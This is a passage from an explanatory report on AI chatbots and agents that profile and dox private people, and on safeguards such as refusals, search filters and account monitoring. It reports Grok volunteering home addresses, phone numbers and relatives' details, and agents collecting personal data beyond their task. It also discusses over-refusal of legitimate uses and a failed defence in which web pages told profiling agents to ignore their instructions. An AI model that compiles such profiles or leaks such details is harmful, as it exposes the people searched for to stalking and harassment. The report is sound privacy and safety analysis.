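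People also disagree about what a model should do. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article on the profiling trial by Paleka and colleagues, reports that about 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. Neither view had a majority, even though the volunteers knew what such an agent could find about them.

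### Requests for home addresses

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested Grok, xAI's chatbot. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reports that the journalists gave the free version the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok flatly refused only once. It gave a correct current home address for ten of the people, a former home address for seven, and a correct work address for another four.

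In about a dozen cases, Grok gave details and purported home addresses for people other than the one the journalists asked about, often several people with similar names. The journalists asked only for an address, but Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similarly simple requests, citing privacy. Grok's behaviour was therefore avoidable in a chatbot with web search, at least for direct requests.

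xAI's written policies were less permissive than its chatbot. The company's terms of service prohibited users from violating a person's privacy. Grok's model card, the document in which xAI described the model and its safeguards, mentioned filters that reject certain classes of harmful request, but did not list stalking, harassment or requests for personal information among them. Terms of service give a company grounds to close an account after misuse. They do not change what the chatbot answers unless the company also trains the model to follow them or builds them into a filter. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

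The test does not show how much Grok added to what people-search sites already offer. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker cited as the source of at least some of the addresses. Harrison Dupré argues that such sites are crowded and confusing, and that Grok was remarkably good at checking their records against social media, workplace websites and school records. That is plausible, but Futurism did not have a person look up the same 33 names with an ordinary search engine. The journalists also needed to be able to confirm the answers, so the 33 people were probably not a random sample of the public.

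Sherman ran a test for the privacy group EPIC in January 2026. He asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. When he pressed Gemini and ChatGPT further, both described the kinds of places where addresses can be found and warned against using an address to stalk or harass anyone. Gemini also named particular people-search sites, while ChatGPT at first gave only general categories.

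Sherman's question did not name anyone, so the chatbots had nobody to look up. Such a question is easier to refuse than one from a user who supplies a name and a believable reason, so the test is weaker evidence than Futurism's about how chatbots treat real people. The follow-up answers are also less alarming than an actual address. Sherman acknowledges that anyone could learn about people-search sites from a search engine, but he is still worried because so many people now turn to chatbots for easy instructions. But the same information helps people find and remove their own listings, and a model that refused to discuss people-search sites at all could not help them do that.

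Sherman places most of the blame on the brokers, which keep selling addresses despite repeated cases of violence. He also criticises AI companies for lobbying to keep the right to scrape anything "publicly available", which brokers also rely on when they copy public records. He expects AI companies to improve their chatbots' answers but keep defending that right, because they depend on scraped data for training.

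### Refusals to compile a profile

Chen and colleagues measured how often each model refused a different task, which was to profile the 30 academics from their main experiment. They tested several models in different modes, including the "deep research" modes in which a company's own agent searches for several minutes and writes a report. They also recorded refusals inside their own profiling agent. A dash in the table means they did not report a result.

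| Model | No web search | Web search | Web search and reasoning | Company's research mode | Researchers' own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | – | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Perplexity refused nobody with web search or in its research mode, and neither did Meta AI's research mode.

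Several models refused most requests when they had no web search and none when they had it. This is the opposite of what would protect people, because without search the models had almost nothing to reveal. Four of the five gave no correct facts, and only about 7% of the facts Gemini gave were correct. Some of the refusals may not have been about privacy, because Chen and colleagues counted every run in which a model declined to answer, which could include runs where it did not recognise the name.

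Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests in Google's research mode, one of 30 in the researchers' agent, and none in ordinary search with reasoning. Google may have added a rule or filter to the research mode that the other two lacked. A regulator who tested only one of the three could reach the wrong conclusion about the others.

GPT-4o, by contrast, refused more often in the agent, going from no refusals in ordinary search to nine out of 30. The agent calls the model many times for each person, which gives it more chances to refuse. But OpenAI's later model, GPT-4.1, refused requests about only one of the academics and none of the 30 volunteers from outside academia.

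These results probably differ from Futurism's finding that ChatGPT and Gemini protected people's addresses because the requests were different. A request for a home address is an obvious warning sign, while a conference organiser might want a summary of a researcher's career. The distinction is reasonable for academics but less reassuring for other people, because a long profile can reveal where someone lives or when they are out even if the user never asks for an address.

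The models in these tests are now old. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro have several successors, and companies can also change a chatbot's safeguards without releasing a new model. Refusal rates from early 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how a chatbot behaves at the end of the year. In the more recent trial by Paleka and colleagues, the agent completed dossiers on about 140 people, so refusals cannot have hindered it much. But the volunteers had all agreed to take part, which would have given the model less reason to refuse if it was told.

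### Privacy instructions and decoys

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse by using a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, to tell them to turn down privacy-related tasks. They tested four stages of their agent's work: scoring search results, extracting information from pages, updating the person's record, and drawing broader conclusions from it. Each stage had between 389 and 586 trials.

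Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen did not refuse at any of the four stages. GPT-4o refused only at the last stage, in about 7% of trials. That figure may overstate how often it refused, because the researchers also counted badly formatted answers as successful defences.

The experiment suggests that adding a paragraph of instructions to an existing model is not enough to prevent this kind of profiling, but it tested only one prompt. Companies have stronger options. They can train a model to refuse, or use a second model to review whole conversations. Google's research mode refused every request, which suggests that a company can block such profiling in its own product.

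Privacy instructions had more effect in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of whether agents with a legitimate task collect personal information they don't need. The researchers ran its 1,182 cases on ten agents that used GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models. Unnecessary collection was widespread, and the worst scores on the two main measures were 52% and 58%. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced the problem by less than half. Labelling information as confidential made leaks worse. Agents that completed more of their tasks also tended to collect and leak more.

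The instructions may have worked better in *PrivacyPeek* because an agent could obey them and still finish its task, whereas in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, collecting personal information was the task. The *PrivacyPeek* results also matter for people whom nobody is trying to harm. An agent that arranges a meeting, for example, could gather details about the other person that its user never wanted, and those details might remain in the user's files.

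Individuals have even less control over what an agent does. Chen and colleagues tested two defences that people could add to their own web pages: text that tells an AI model to ignore its original instructions, and invented facts. Neither defence worked in more than 0.23% of trials with any of the four models, and using both together never worked.

One volunteer in the trial by Paleka and colleagues tried more elaborate decoys. According to 爱范儿, these included an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered dates for an internship. The agent checked them against other sources and reported that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring their details. Only the invented girlfriend had a noticeable effect, which was to make the agent use about 5% more of its budget.

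One volunteer is not much evidence, but the result makes sense because a person can falsify a few pages but has no control over the rest. When Chen and colleagues showed their 30 volunteers what the agent had found, 75% saw information published without their consent, and all of them said the sources were beyond their control. False details can also mislead employers and friends, who are less likely than an agent to check them against other pages.

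### What refusals cannot prevent

Profiling consists largely of small, individually harmless tasks, such as deciding whether a page is relevant, summarising it or comparing two dates. The account-matching system built by Lermen and colleagues, for example, consists mainly of summaries and comparisons. People ask models to do such tasks all day, so a model that refused them would be a very poor product. The harm comes from combining the results, and a model that handles one task may have no information about the rest. This is probably why the system prompt failed in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

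Users can alter open-weight models to refuse less, and the developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Some may need no alteration. DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight, refused none of the requests from Chen and colleagues in any mode. The German phishing trial also relied on small open-weight models. Such models have improved since, so a determined attacker does not need the cooperation of a leading AI company.

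A refusal also leaves the underlying record available elsewhere. If a people-search site sells a woman's current address, a man whose chatbot refuses to find it can still buy it there.

If no site lists the address, however, an agent would have to work it out from scattered clues. 爱范儿 reports that in the trial by Paleka and colleagues, the agent found the home address of a volunteer who believed it was not recorded anywhere online. Someone who could not do that work alone would have no cheap substitute for the agent, so refusals may help most when the person being searched for has already opted out of people-search sites or been helped by a deletion law.

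### Impulsive users and legitimate users

A refusal can be useful even if a determined person could get the same address elsewhere. Some people who want to frighten a stranger are angry only for an evening. They may act before they calm down if a chatbot supplies the address in seconds, but some will lose interest if they have to find a people-search site, open an account and pay. Grok instead made harassment easier by volunteering phone numbers and relatives' addresses, which gave an angry user more people to contact and more ways to contact them.

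None of the tests measured how many people give up after a refusal. The closest evidence is the belief of one person, mentioned earlier, that harassers had lost interest because they found so little information. Harassers are probably more likely than murderers to act on impulse. The men who killed Amy Boyer, Daniel Anderl and the Hortmans all planned their attacks, and a refusal would probably have delayed them at most.

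The value of a refusal depends heavily on this unknown number. In the earlier example, the model refused 90 dangerous requests and 990 innocent ones. If 80 of the dangerous users find the address elsewhere and ten give up, the model has turned away 99 innocent users for each dangerous one it stopped. Refusing could still be worthwhile for a private person's current home address, because an old friend who is turned away loses a few minutes, or a few dollars at a people-search site, while a victim could lose much more. The case for refusing is weaker for job history, which has many more innocent uses and is usually less dangerous.

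Innocent users also differ in how easily they can manage without a chatbot. Process servers and journalists can use people-search sites and public records. A friend may only need to make contact, and the chatbots in Sherman's test offered to help with that, for example by finding an official business contact. This is often a good compromise because it gives the friend most of what they want without revealing where anyone lives, but it does not help a process server who has to find the person at home.

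People who want to check their own exposure lose more from refusals, because they cannot learn from a people-search site what an agent can find. Chen and colleagues used their agent's findings to help volunteers send websites specific erasure requests, which led to the removal of the original pages and of copies on other sites. If every chatbot refused this work, a potential victim could not see the profile that a stalker with a less restricted model could produce.

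Lin, Pi and colleagues note in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that mainstream assistants often refuse requests that resemble doxxing. They built their own system to profile people who had authorised it. Strict refusals can thus lead well-meaning developers to create profiling tools that the large companies don't control, and some of these tools will not ask for consent.

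AI companies could let people profile themselves after an identity check, much as Acxiom and California's DROP verify people before acting on a request. The companies would then not need to guess the user's purpose. But someone in hiding may not want to prove their identity to an AI company, and an abusive partner with access to the victim's documents might pass the check.

### Limits on search, accounts and brokers

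An AI company can control what its search tool returns as well as what its model says. For example, it could leave out people-search sites or remove private people's home addresses from the results. If Grok's search tool had done this, Grok could not have repeated the addresses that came from a broker. The method does not depend on the model's assessment of the user, so it blocks everyone, including people looking for their own listings. It also would not stop an agent from inferring an address from other pages.

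Search companies could apply similar limits to the results they sell to other developers. That might affect some agents that run on open-weight models, since a model on someone's own computer still needs a source of information. The companies would have to decide who counts as a private person, and a rule that hid a landlord's or politician's address could obstruct legitimate reporting.

By monitoring accounts, an AI company can spot patterns that aren't visible in any single request. If an account profiles 500 private people in a week, the company can ask the user for an explanation or ban them. Monitoring is likely to be better at catching mass fraud than stalking, because a stalker may look up only one person, and repeated searches for the same name could also come from a worried parent, a fan or the person themselves. Monitoring also requires the company to keep and examine private conversations,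 including those of victims who ask a chatbot for advice.

A ban is more useful if the company can connect an agent's actions to a particular customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) studies how to trace AI agents back to their owners. It lists fake references that scammers' agents might use, such as legal case numbers and repair references. In principle, a victim could report such a number and an AI company could search its logs for it. This would help mainly after a fraud had begun, and only if the company had logs.

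Data brokers could also check automated customers, for example by limiting the number of searches per account and asking heavy users what their lookups are for. Vermont's new vetting rule will require some brokers to do part of this from 2027. Such checks would apply whatever model the customer used, a major advantage over relying on models to refuse. But brokers may be unable to tell a single lookup by an agent from one by a person. They also earn money from each sale, so without a legal duty they have little reason to turn customers away.

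Websites that hold personal information can also make it harder to collect. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* mentions restricting access to user data and detecting automated scraping, but says effective countermeasures are hard to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers remove hidden data from files and use initials in award announcements where full names are unnecessary. One version of their agent collected 49 PDFs and 49 images. Fifteen of the PDFs had author and producer details in their hidden data, and seven of the images still had data about the camera, creator or location. They did not test whether cleaning such files would make profiles less accurate.

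Chen and colleagues found that AI search features sometimes still displayed personal information, including phone numbers, after users had deleted the original posts. When they reported the problem to the platforms, some did not reply, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as the companies do for cyberattacks. The researchers withheld their own agent because others might misuse it. That was probably sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test on newer models.

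*AgentDoxx* (2026) first tried to identify the people in all 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed its checks. Because the researchers had no record of the interviewees' real identities, they then created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people whose identities they knew.

A company could run the artificial interviews through its finished product, with the normal safeguards switched on, and count both refusals and correct identifications. It would also need to test innocent requests, such as a user's search for their own old accounts, because otherwise a model that refused to look up anyone would get the best score.
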